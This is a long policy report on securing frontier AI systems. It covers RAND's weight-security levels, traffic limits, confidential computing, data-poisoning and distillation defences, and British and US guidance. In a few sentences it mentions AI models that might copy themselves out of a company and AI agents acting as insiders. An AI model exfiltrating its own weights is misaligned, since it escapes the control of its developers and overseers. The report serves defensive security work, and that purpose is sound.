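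Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, which could mean that thefts are rare or that they are well hidden. The lack of known cases isn't evidence of hidden thefts, since a rival may find it cheaper to distil a model or to start from one whose weights are freely available. Break-ins at other well-defended organisations are a better reason for concern. RAND's examples include American intelligence agencies, Google, and Microsoft, from which a hacking group stole source code in 2022. AI developers therefore can't assume that their weights are safe.

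### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

RAND's first urgent recommendations are to have a security plan and to control copies of the weights. Researchers often duplicate a model to run an experiment, and an attacker can steal a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server even if security is strong elsewhere. At SL2, the developer searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't make more copies on their own. Setting up a new data centre, for instance, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

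Next, the developer reduces the number of people with access. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits what they can take out. Up to 50 can work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and only 20 can make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, and others thought that cut was unnecessary or impractical.

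Two-person approval protects the software that controls access. Under SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no emergency command may let a programmer skip the second approval. An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers could still propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that other staff can notice the change and block it.

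Insider-threat programmes address the people who still have access. At SL3, the developer checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a U.S. Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This suggests reporting can help, although the figure covers only insiders who were caught.

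Background checks are less useful against employees who don't know whom they are helping. A foreign agent can pose as someone who shares the employee's aims. In RAND's example, the agent tells an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft would help slow it down. Such a person may have a clean record and no interest in money, so a developer shouldn't rely on vetting to justify giving more people access.

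### Interfaces that resist copying

Most researchers need to use the weights but don't need to read them, so the developer can require researchers to work through a restricted interface. The interface for customers accepts and returns text. For researchers who fine-tune the model, RAND suggests one interface that takes inputs and returns only the results from the model's last layer, and another that handles the signals used to adjust the model during training.

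Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. If a function returns one weight at a time, an employee can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. Even a function that lets researchers choose their own measure of the model's error can leak the weights. RAND also warns that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings require full access, so a developer that adopts SL3 would have to replace or isolate those tools.

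For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests that the developer either let them run any code but limit how much data comes out, or let them work without limits in a room with no outside connections and no storage devices. The room is more flexible, but it costs more and is difficult to provide for a large staff.

### Encryption during use

Confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported, helps protect the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption doesn't. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. That area runs only code that the developer has checked and digitally signed, and the code outputs the model's answers but never the weights or the decryption key.

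In 2024, the protections available for AI chips did not defend against someone with physical access to the machine. As of March 2026, commercial products were still not designed to withstand physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips also can't enforce memory protection without the server's main processor. An attacker might also get data out by combining several operations that the system allows individually.

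Confidential computing stops many network attacks, which is a good reason to adopt it now. But a developer that rents its machines must also trust anyone with physical access to them.

### Limits on outbound traffic

Model weights are much larger than most stolen secrets, so a developer can give its security team more time to notice a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

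RAND proposes much tighter limits. For SL4, it gives the example of a hardware restriction, such as a low-capacity cable, that caps outgoing data at 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work well with each weight stored in only 4 bits, which would halve the size of this file. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts process each token. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how these reductions shorten the copying time.

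| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 5% of the full size per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (1,000 GB) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit version (500 GB) | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version (125 GB) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 years |

RAND therefore advises developers to set the limit as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. In the example, a limit of 5% of the reduced size would be 5 gigabytes a year.

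Some of RAND's other figures are looser. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take out the 4-bit version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. The total of 600 gigabytes a year is also far above the 1% annual limit that RAND gives as an example in the same passage. A developer should set the limit for all accounts together and then divide it among researchers.

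Legitimate traffic is a bigger difficulty. If 10,000 customers are each receiving 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends 16 megabits per second of ordinary text, enough to carry the full model out in less than six days. The 5% limit would allow about 400 tokens per second, enough for only eight of these customers. Compressing the text would help, and so would spreading customers over many separate copies of the model, each with its own limit. But an attacker who broke into several of those systems could take a different part of the weights from each.

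RAND's experts argued heatedly about traffic limits, partly because a strict limit is practical for a research system that returns a few charts and test scores, but much less so for a popular chatbot. The developer of a public service also has to check outgoing data, because malicious code could disguise pieces of the weights as answers to a customer. RAND recommends watching for unusual volumes of traffic and for large amounts of output that a human couldn't read.

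Traffic limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the developer needs locked server rooms and device searches as well.

### Outside testing

RAND recommends outside tests from security level 2 (SL2) upwards, where an accredited firm tries to break in before the developer considers the system secure. At SL3, a more skilled team receives the system's design and source code, a large budget and an employee's login, so that it can act as a dishonest insider. SL4 adds attempts to get past the guards. It also adds software that runs inside the protected system and repeatedly tries to send copies of itself to the internet, where the arrival of a copy shows that the isolation has failed.

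These tests can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. A team's failure to steal the weights in a month may be only weak evidence that a state willing to spend years would also fail. The result is still much better evidence of security than a written policy, particularly if the testers had insider access and could choose their methods.

### Work towards SL5

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. In March 2026 they published version 0.1 of their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. The first version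 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Although it is called a standard, it is a preliminary, non-binding draft.

They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They also protect more than RAND did. Besides the weights, they cover research secrets, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out. They consider AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company, but the first version has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

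In this design, the developer trains and studies its models on a network with no outside connections. Smaller "weight enclaves" within this network hold the weights and run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on its outbound connection is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Staff must carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

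This last rule could seriously restrict training. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which must exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be impossible under their limit. One idea, which they call speculative, is for the sites to train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

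They also acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet employees well enough without government help, and that no existing method reliably detects poisoned material from a sophisticated attacker, even though the standard requires developers to isolate and screen all outside data.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5. RAND's 2024 report, on which Nevo was the lead author, had already concluded that developers would probably need help from the national security community. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding controls for AI hardware. It also finds that, outside classified settings, current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic emissions.

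RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its framework to the methods behind the models, listing 44 ways to steal technical know-how and proposing a separate set of five levels. Traffic limits do little to prevent this kind of theft, because a researcher can reveal an important training technique in a short conversation. A company that secures its weights can still lose much of its lead when an employee talks to a competitor.

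### NIST's draft on AI data centres

In July 2026, NIST released a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took public comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that this guidance misses. They cover only the computing environment. A related project will cover buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff.

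Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone receives requests from outside, the computing zone trains and runs models, the storage zone holds data, and the management zone runs and monitors the rest. For weight theft, the most important boundary is the access zone, where an "AI gateway" receives customers' queries. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers there, and mention that high-security centres can limit the rate of traffic in and out. They don't suggest a limit, so a developer would still have to consult RAND's work or calculate one itself.

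The draft names insiders as a critical risk and includes AI agents among them, since agents can also hold access rights and act on their own. It also describes several dangers particular to shared hardware. For example, if an operator doesn't clear a chip's memory after one customer's job, the next customer may read what is left. Its remedies include confidential computing, human approval before a model goes into use, and checking every request, even those from inside the network.

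Some of Guo and Tomlinson's claims for these remedies are too strong. They write that confidential computing keeps data isolated even from the data centre's operator, but the operator has physical access to the machines, and Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial products don't defend against physical attacks. The final version should state this limit, because a model owner might otherwise trust an operator more than the hardware justifies.

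Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among three parties with different interests. Tenants want to keep their applications and data private. Model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms. Operators have to protect the data centre from malicious code a tenant might bring in. Mondaq's legal commentary interprets this as shared responsibility, with more emphasis on the operator's obligations.

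But the draft doesn't formally assign duties. The operator would naturally clear the chips' memory, the model owner would decide who may copy the weights, and tenants would protect their own logins. Other tasks are harder to assign. If data starts leaving the building at an unusual rate, the operator can see the traffic, but perhaps only the model owner knows whether the transfer is authorised. Unless their contract specifies who must call whom and who can cut the connection, each may wait for the other to act until the transfer is complete.

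### What developers say about their own security

Several developers have published policies that use their own scales to link a model's capabilities to the security it needs. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had activated its "ASL-3" security standard, which it said was aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Although it sounds similar to RAND's SL3, ASL-3 has different requirements, and a company can meet its own standard without adopting every measure on RAND's list.

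RAND doesn't certify companies. It says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that experts may disagree about whether a real system meets them. In 2024, it found that frontier model developers had not yet fully implemented its most urgent recommendations, although many organisations already used the more basic measures.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an author of the SL5 standard said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. This practice falls short of SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. The speaker named no companies and expected the practice to decline, so her remark is a useful but informal warning and can't support a rating of any one developer. She also gave her own estimate of the industry's security level, which she said was "not publicly stated anywhere".

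Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 standard, but this doesn't show that either company meets any particular security level. According to the standard's acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

A single security level for a whole company could also mislead. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer must protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations on a customer's premises. A company might protect its API servers well while its researchers work with unprotected copies, and a thief would target those copies. To make a credible claim, a developer would therefore name the model and the settings covered, and state who tested them and with what access. It could publish this without giving an attacker useful details of its defences.

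## What the published guidance covers and leaves out

RAND's reports cover weight theft, the joint guidance of May 2025 covers training data, and the advisory of September 2026 covers distillation. A developer that wants one text on all three threats has to use broader guidance on AI security. The main texts of this kind give precise instructions for recording and checking training data, but their advice on protecting weights is mostly general, and they include very little on defending against distillation.

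### The main texts

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles covering an AI system from its design to the deletion of its data. In the provisions under each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so a company that doesn't meet a requirement breaks no law, but it can't honestly claim to follow the code.

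The code became the basis of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The first version, from April 2025, expanded the 13 principles into 72 items that a company can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The December 2025 version is a full European Standard, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard's wording on the three threats is almost identical to that of the British code.

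The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body, published *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* in 2025. Most of it is short numbered items, so a company can use it as a checklist. The group defines "shall" as an absolute requirement of the specification, but says elsewhere that it wants to support practitioners rather than stipulate requirements.

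*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) describes how Google checks that its AI security controls work and advises other organisations on doing the same.

### How specific they are

The table grades each text by its most specific instruction on each threat. "General outcome" means the text states a desired result or names a type of measure, but leaves the company to decide how much is enough. "Specific control" means an outside reviewer could check the measure without first deciding how much is enough.

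| Text | Distillation | Data poisoning | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government and ETSI | General outcome: "placing limits on model access rate" | Specific control: "the URL of the scraped page, and the date/time" | General outcome: "proportionate protections" |
| M3AAWG | Absent | Specific control: "an integrity check using SHA256 or higher" | Specific control: "stored encrypted on disk" |
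| Grzelak and colleagues (Google) | General outcome: "robust rate-limiting" | Specific control: "tamper-evident metadata" on each dataset | General outcome: "strong authentication and access controls" |

Distillation gets the least coverage, and none of these texts mentions it by name. The UK government requires developers who offer an API to apply controls against attacks through it, and gives query limits only as an example. It also recommends checking that a model's answers don't let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model. This check is sensible against the attack that recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, but it doesn't help against distillation, because a student model can learn from any useful answer.

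Grzelak and colleagues recommend rate limits and monitoring to defend against model extraction, which they describe as an attempt to recreate a model's weights from its responses to large numbers of queries. An attacker using distillation only needs to train a model that behaves similarly, which doesn't require recreating the weights.

Timing explains part of the gap. The British code, the M3AAWG practices and the ETSI standard all appeared before February 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described distillation attempts against their models. The intended readers of the guidance may explain more of it. The UK government wrote its code for any organisation that builds or runs an AI system, and most of these have no model that a foreign competitor would want to copy. Its list of attacks that companies should plan for includes data poisoning and two attacks that reveal training data, but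 not model extraction.

The grades for data poisoning overstate how much protection the guidance provides. Under the British code, developers should record the address of each page they collect and the time of collection so that they can later check whether a reported attack got into their data. If someone reports that a website served poisoned pages in the first week of May, a developer can use these records to check whether it collected anything from that site that week. The records don't include what the pages contained, so the developer also needs a copy or a hash of each page.

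M3AAWG requires hashes, but it explicitly leaves out where and how a developer obtained the data, and most poisoning by outsiders would happen during collection. None of the specific controls in the table would keep out a page that was malicious from the start.

M3AAWG's only specific control against copying model weights is to encrypt them when they aren't in use. This is a recommendation, whereas the same list requires companies to encrypt customers' stored conversations. A company could therefore leave its weights unencrypted and still meet every M3AAWG requirement for stored data. By comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders.

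### Thresholds, tests and responsibility

None of these texts sets a maximum number of queries, a limit on outgoing data or a score that a poisoning filter must reach. M3AAWG requires organisations to define their own thresholds for responding to incidents. An auditor could check that a company has set them, but even a very high threshold would pass.

In the British code, the precise instructions also tend to be less binding than the vague ones. Developers "shall" document where public training data came from, but the record "should" include the address and time. They "shall" protect their API, but query limits are only one example of how to do so. A company can therefore meet the requirements while skipping the parts that a reviewer could most easily check.

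M3AAWG only recommends that developers sign their weights, but it requires every machine that runs the model to verify the signature. A developer that follows only the requirements will therefore have no signature to verify.

The guidance on testing is similarly open-ended. The UK government requires a security assessment before release and recommends independent testers, but sets no pass mark. Grzelak and colleagues explain that a simple pass mark would be hard to set because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A few good results therefore give less assurance than they would with ordinary software, and a carefully designed input may still produce bad behaviour.

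The British code and the ETSI standard are strongest on responsibility. They divide duties among developers, system operators who deploy the models, and "data custodians" who control the data, though one company may hold all three roles. But the provision on API attacks applies to developers that offer an API, and much of the distillation traffic described in the September advisory went through resellers and aggregators. The UK government also says that firms that sell models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to fall within the code's scope. Some aggregators could therefore argue that the code doesn't apply to them, although they may hold the information that would identify a distiller.

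The ETSI standard has minor errors of its own, which a company trying to follow it closely will run into. It refers readers to its clause on infrastructure for provisions on open-source models, but that clause contains none. It also lists the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy as a reference, although NIST had published a new edition earlier in 2025.

### NIST's draft profile and the attack catalogues

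*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is draft general guidance from NIST that applies its existing Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework groups security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each desired outcome, the draft covers what changes when a company secures its AI systems, uses AI for defence, or faces attackers who use AI. It also gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*).

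A company can use a priority number to decide what to work on first, but not to judge when it has done enough. The profile also has a very wide audience, and its examples include restaurants that forecast demand, power grids that balance loads, and companies that develop AI. Megas and colleagues do cover the security of models and data, and they warn that some weaknesses in training data are hard to fix after discovery. For more detailed instructions, they refer to a separate NIST project that adapts the SP 800-53 controls to AI systems.

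The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release the next version, an initial public draft, in 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Draft NIST Guidelines Rethink Cybersecurity for the AI Era*. It is too early for a company to build its compliance programme around the draft's exact wording.

NIST's attack taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS are reference works, so they are hard to grade alongside documents that tell companies what to do. The taxonomy leaves out break-ins, and ATLAS didn't cover all the distillers' practices that the September advisory describes.

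ETSI cites both works only as background, so a developer can ignore them and still meet the standard. Yet they contain much of the technical detail that a developer needs.

### What a complete text would contain

No single existing text has all the parts that a developer would need. The table lists them, with the closest available model for each.

| Part | What it should settle | Closest existing model |
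|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, copies and services it covers, and who is responsible | The roles in the British code |
| Attacker assumptions | The attacker's access, skill, budget and time | RAND's five security levels |
| Controls by stage | What to do from data collection to deletion | The five phases in the British code |
| Evidence of compliance | The record or test that shows each control works | ETSI's companion document on conformance |
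| Incident response | Who acts, how quickly, and what evidence they keep | NIST's planned revision of its incident guidance |
| Information sharing | What a company tells other developers, hosts and authorities | The September 2026 advisory |
| Revision date | When the issuer will review the text | None of the texts graded above |

The most useful improvement to the existing texts would be to state which attackers each protection is meant to stop. The requirement for "proportionate protections" on weights, for example, doesn't say this. Encrypted storage and a short access list may be proportionate against an opportunistic hacker, but they do almost nothing against a dishonest engineer who is on the list. If the provision named that engineer as an attacker, a reviewer could test the protections by giving someone an engineer's login and asking them to get a copy of the weights out.

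Developers also have to apply the controls at the right stage. During data collection, they record and hash the data, because they can't reconstruct it later from websites that have changed. During training, they limit who can copy the weights and save earlier versions of the model. Before release, they search for backdoors and decide which API features to offer. After release, they look for linked accounts and unusual outgoing traffic. When they retire the model, they delete the remaining copies, since an old model may still be useful to a thief.

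Guidance can call for evidence without setting numbers that would soon be out of date. For example, a provision on distillation could read: "A developer that sells API access shall link accounts that share payment details or other strong identifiers, and apply a query limit to each linked group. Every month, it shall record how many groups exceeded the limit, how many it investigated, and how many turned out to be legitimate." The developer still chooses the limit, but a reviewer can see whether it ever flags anyone and how often it flags legitimate customers.

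If a developer relies on altering its model's answers as a defence, the provision should also require the developer to report how many queries the simulated attacker could make and which API features it could use, because some of these defences work only against a passive attacker.

Incident plans need a different first step for each threat. After discovering a distillation campaign, the provider should save the logs before it closes the accounts involved, because the closures will alert the attacker. After discovering poisoned data, it should stop any training that uses the data and find out which models were already trained on it. After a suspected weight theft, it should cut the outgoing connection and revoke logins immediately, even if that interrupts the service.

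The UK government already requires companies to write and test an incident plan for their AI systems, without going into this detail. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, and to examine how logging practices should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop asked for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Such terms are especially important to a developer that rents servers, because the host may notice a theft first.

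The British code requires a public policy for receiving reports of security flaws, and it requires developers to warn operators about threats they can't resolve. But it has no provision for telling a competing developer about a network of fraudulent accounts. Complete guidance on information sharing would specify what to share, such as account patterns and network addresses, and what to leave out, such as customers' prompts. It would still need legal backing that voluntary guidance can't provide.

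The text should also carry a review date, because M3AAWG promises to update its practices as technology changes but doesn't say when. An annual review would be reasonable for most controls, but the list of distillation methods may need updating more often because attackers can change their routing software in days.

### Open-weight developers, cloud hosts and small firms

An open-weight developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, so it needs to prevent theft only until release. After release, query limits don't prevent distillation, because a distiller can run the model on its own hardware. The UK government says some provisions in its guidance are less applicable to open-source models and refers developers to its implementation guide.

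Poisoning is a greater danger for developers who release model weights openly, because they can't recall the copies. If someone finds a backdoor a month after release, the developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but many users will keep running the old version. It therefore makes sense to require more thorough backdoor testing before an open release than before an API launch, where the developer can switch the model off.

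Users also need to know that the file they downloaded is genuine. The British code requires developers to publish hashes for model components they share. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes a more ambitious three-stage scheme. A developer first signs its models, then links the signatures into a record of each model's origins, and finally adds formal statements about the model that other companies can check automatically against their own rules. A signed model may still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

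Some model file formats can hold code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. Grzelak and colleagues point to Safetensors, which stores only weights and descriptive information. Guidance for open-weight developers could require a format of this kind.

A cloud host holds other companies' weights and controls the machines, but may know little about the models. The provisions for hosts should cover physical access, clearing chip memory between customers, and monitoring outgoing traffic. The host and the model owner should agree in advance how large a transfer must be to need the owner's approval. If the host also sells access to models, it should have the same duty as a developer to look for linked accounts, because it may be the only one with the customers' payment details.

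Small firms need a shorter list. RAND expects organisations to be able to implement its 262 controls within six to 12 months, or about five to ten a week. A start-up with one security engineer couldn't do that, and if it only adapts a freely available model, it has little reason to. It would do better to verify the model's signature, check the data it adds, and protect its customers' information. For the rest, it could rely on its cloud host, if the host supplies evidence of its own controls.

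Company size is a poor measure of risk, because a firm with 30 employees could own a model that a foreign intelligence service wants. Exemptions for small firms should therefore depend on what the model can do as well as the number of staff.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company with 150 employees sells access to one language model. The model has 70 billion parameters and takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The company trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, with some data from two contractors. It rents its servers and receives about 600,000 requests a day from 20,000 customer accounts.

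An AI developer should first list every copy of its model weights and everyone who can reach them. It can then delete stray copies, encrypt the rest, require hardware security keys for access, and log every read of the files. These measures are cheap, and most also protect the stored training data.

A traffic alarm is easier to set for this company than for a large provider. If the average answer is 500 tokens, at four bytes per token, customers receive about 1.2 gigabytes of text a day. If the company sets the alarm at 3 gigabytes a day, a thief could take 1.8 gigabytes a day without triggering it. Copying the model would then take 78 days, or 19 days for a version compressed to four bits per weight. The real service would send more than bare text, so the company would have to measure its normal traffic before choosing the alarm level.

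The company should record the address, time and hash of every page it collects to guard against poisoning. At 1,000 tokens per page, the training set contains 1.4 billion pages. At 200 bytes each, the records fill 280 gigabytes, and the full text fills about 5.6 terabytes. Both fit on a few ordinary drives, so cost is a weak reason not to keep them. The company should also have each contractor sign the data it supplies, and save the model before and after training on each contractor's data.

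Distillation is harder to detect. Suppose a company's average customer makes 30 requests a day, and a competitor opens 200 accounts and makes 1,150 requests from each over 45 days, the average per account in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Each account would make about 26 requests a day, and the whole campaign would be less than 1% of the company's traffic. A limit on each account would not stop this, so the company has to look for accounts that share payment details, registration patterns or unusually similar prompts.

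A provider with 20,000 accounts can have a person review the accounts its software flags. If the software flags 1% of them, one employee spending 20 minutes on each could review all 200 in less than two weeks. At the same rate, a provider with 10 million accounts would have 100,000 to review.

### Where the measures conflict

An AI company's efforts to detect distillation attacks conflict with its customers' privacy, because finding similar prompts across accounts requires keeping and comparing what customers write. M3AAWG requires that users be able to delete their interaction history and recommends letting them choose how long the company stores it. Someone running a distillation campaign could use these controls to delete the evidence regularly.

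A reasonable compromise is to keep two kinds of record. Customers control their conversation history and can delete it at any time. The company keeps a limited security log for, say, 90 days, recording the number of requests, their general subject, and a coded version of the payment details. It saves full prompts only for accounts under investigation and explains these practices in its published policy. Such a limited log would make similarly worded prompts harder to detect, which is a real drawback. The log may also still count as personal data, since the UK government warns that data protection duties can apply to pseudonymised information. The company would need legal advice before relying on this approach.

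Training on stored conversations creates another risk, because any customer can put text into the training set. The company should keep security logs out of its training data and apply its poisoning checks to any conversations it does use.

Defending against poisoning and defending against theft call for different backup policies. To recover from a backdoor, a company needs an earlier, clean version of its model, and the British code recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. But M3AAWG recommends erasing outdated weights, and every extra copy gives a thief another target. The company could keep two or three earlier versions encrypted and offline, require two people to unlock them, and delete the rest.

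Searching for backdoors also requires access to the weights, which the company is trying to restrict. It could have a few employees do this work on an isolated machine, or let outside testers submit tests for those employees to run. The second arrangement protects the weights better, but the testers may miss problems they would have found by examining the model directly.

M3AAWG recommends that developers list their training data sources. A full list of web domains would help researchers find problems, but it would also show attackers which lapsed domains to buy before the developer next downloads from them. The developer could instead publish the types of sources and their approximate shares, and show the complete list to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. It can publish more once it has stored and hashed its own copy of the pages, because buying a lapsed domain then affects what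 the model learns only if the developer collects the pages again.

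## How voluntary guidance is drafted

The published guidance has gaps partly because of when officials drafted it and whom they consulted. Since July 2025 the White House has called for work on AI security in four documents, and in each it tells officials to work with AI companies. NIST usually lets anyone comment on its drafts, but in October 2026 it released a set of practices on AI incidents after a faster process, in which a group of companies and other organisations gave feedback. Congress is considering bills to ask NIST for more, including an official definition of a distillation attack.

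### What the White House asked for

President Trump released his AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The recommendation that led to new NIST guidance is mostly about responding to AI incidents after they happen. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted it to a NIST workshop in *AI Incident Management*. It calls on the government, not developers, to add AI incidents to existing response doctrine and best practices, with NIST leading the work alongside the AI and cybersecurity industries. The stated aim is to limit the damage to critical services when AI systems fail.

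Nine months later, on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who signed it, promised that the administration would share what it knew about distillation campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with industry, and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign actors responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026).

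Uren thought these steps were reasonable but wouldn't stop Chinese distillation, and he criticised Kratsios for leaving out export controls on chips. But the memorandum seems to have had some effect as a request for guidance. Four and a half months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory, with the shared information and recommended practices that Kratsios had promised.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It made protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries national policy, but none of its instructions mentions distillation, data poisoning or model weights. It mainly deals with what advanced models could do to other people's computers. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", under which a company could show the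 government a new model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The provision closest to addressing weight theft is a condition that the government protect the models it receives, including from its own insiders.

The 60 days ended on 1 August, so a public comment period of ordinary length would have taken most of that time. The agencies also had to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, with the director of the NSA deciding which models the framework covers. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test could help attackers, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the threshold for coverage is sensible.

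A second presidential document from June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals more directly with protecting AI developers. It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The government could help companies vet staff, test their defences and secure their data centres. The SL5 standard's drafters thought private companies might need help with vetting.

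| Document | Date | What officials should produce | With whom | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, recommendation on incidents | July 2025 | Standards and response plans that include AI | AI and cybersecurity industries | Failures of AI systems |
| NSTM-4 | 23 April 2026 | Best practices, shared information | Private industry | Distillation |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | A voluntary framework for early access to models | AI developers | Models' hacking abilities; theft of intellectual property in general |
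| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Security partnerships | Willing companies | Distillation and other threats to advanced AI |

Partnerships can deliver help faster than published guidance, and they let the government share secrets it couldn't publish. But a small developer outside the partnership may not learn which attacks the NSA has seen, and outside researchers can't check whether the advice is good.

Neither June document mentions data poisoning. The most detailed official advice on that subject is the joint guidance of May 2025, which came out two months before the Action Plan. Agencies can therefore produce guidance without such a presidential request.

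### The British and American routes

The British government consulted on a draft of its AI security code, published the final version in 2025, and turned it into a European Standard through ETSI. The deadline for national standards bodies to adopt it came about 17 months after ETSI's first version.

The British consultation was probably the best opportunity to influence the code's provisions on the three threats, because ETSI barely changed their wording. It took place before the distillation disclosures of February 2026, so commenters had much less reason to ask for a control specific to distillation.

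This route gives a text more authority at each stage, which helps a company that sells in many countries and would rather follow one standard than 20. It also makes early mistakes harder to correct, because once national bodies have adopted a standard and withdrawn conflicting ones, improving a weak provision, such as one on query limits, means going back through the standards process.

NIST keeps its texts open to change for longer. It publishes a draft, collects comments, revises the text and may ask for comments again. Commenters had at most two months to respond to the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), from December 2025 to the end of January, including the year-end holidays. NIST also held a workshop on the profile that January (NIST, 2026). For SP 800-239, its analysis of AI data centres, commenters had at least eight weeks, from July to 25 September 2026.

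An eight-week comment period is long enough for a cloud provider with a policy department, but demanding for a start-up whose only security engineer is already busy with other work. Opening a draft to comment therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced set of responses, though it does let academics and customers object without an invitation.

NIST warns in its draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) that it may have to release comments under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Access to the comments makes it easier to trace how commenters influenced the guidance. For example, if a chip company objects to a warning about its hardware and the next draft omits the warning, anyone with both drafts and the comment can infer that the objection probably led to the change, though the company may also have been right.

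The same comparison would show whether the comments improved the text. The draft of SP 800-239, for example, overstates how well confidential computing protects data from a data centre's operator. If commenters pointed this out, the revised version should correct or defend the claim. NIST could make such checks much easier by publishing the comments with a short reply to each, so that nobody has to request the records.

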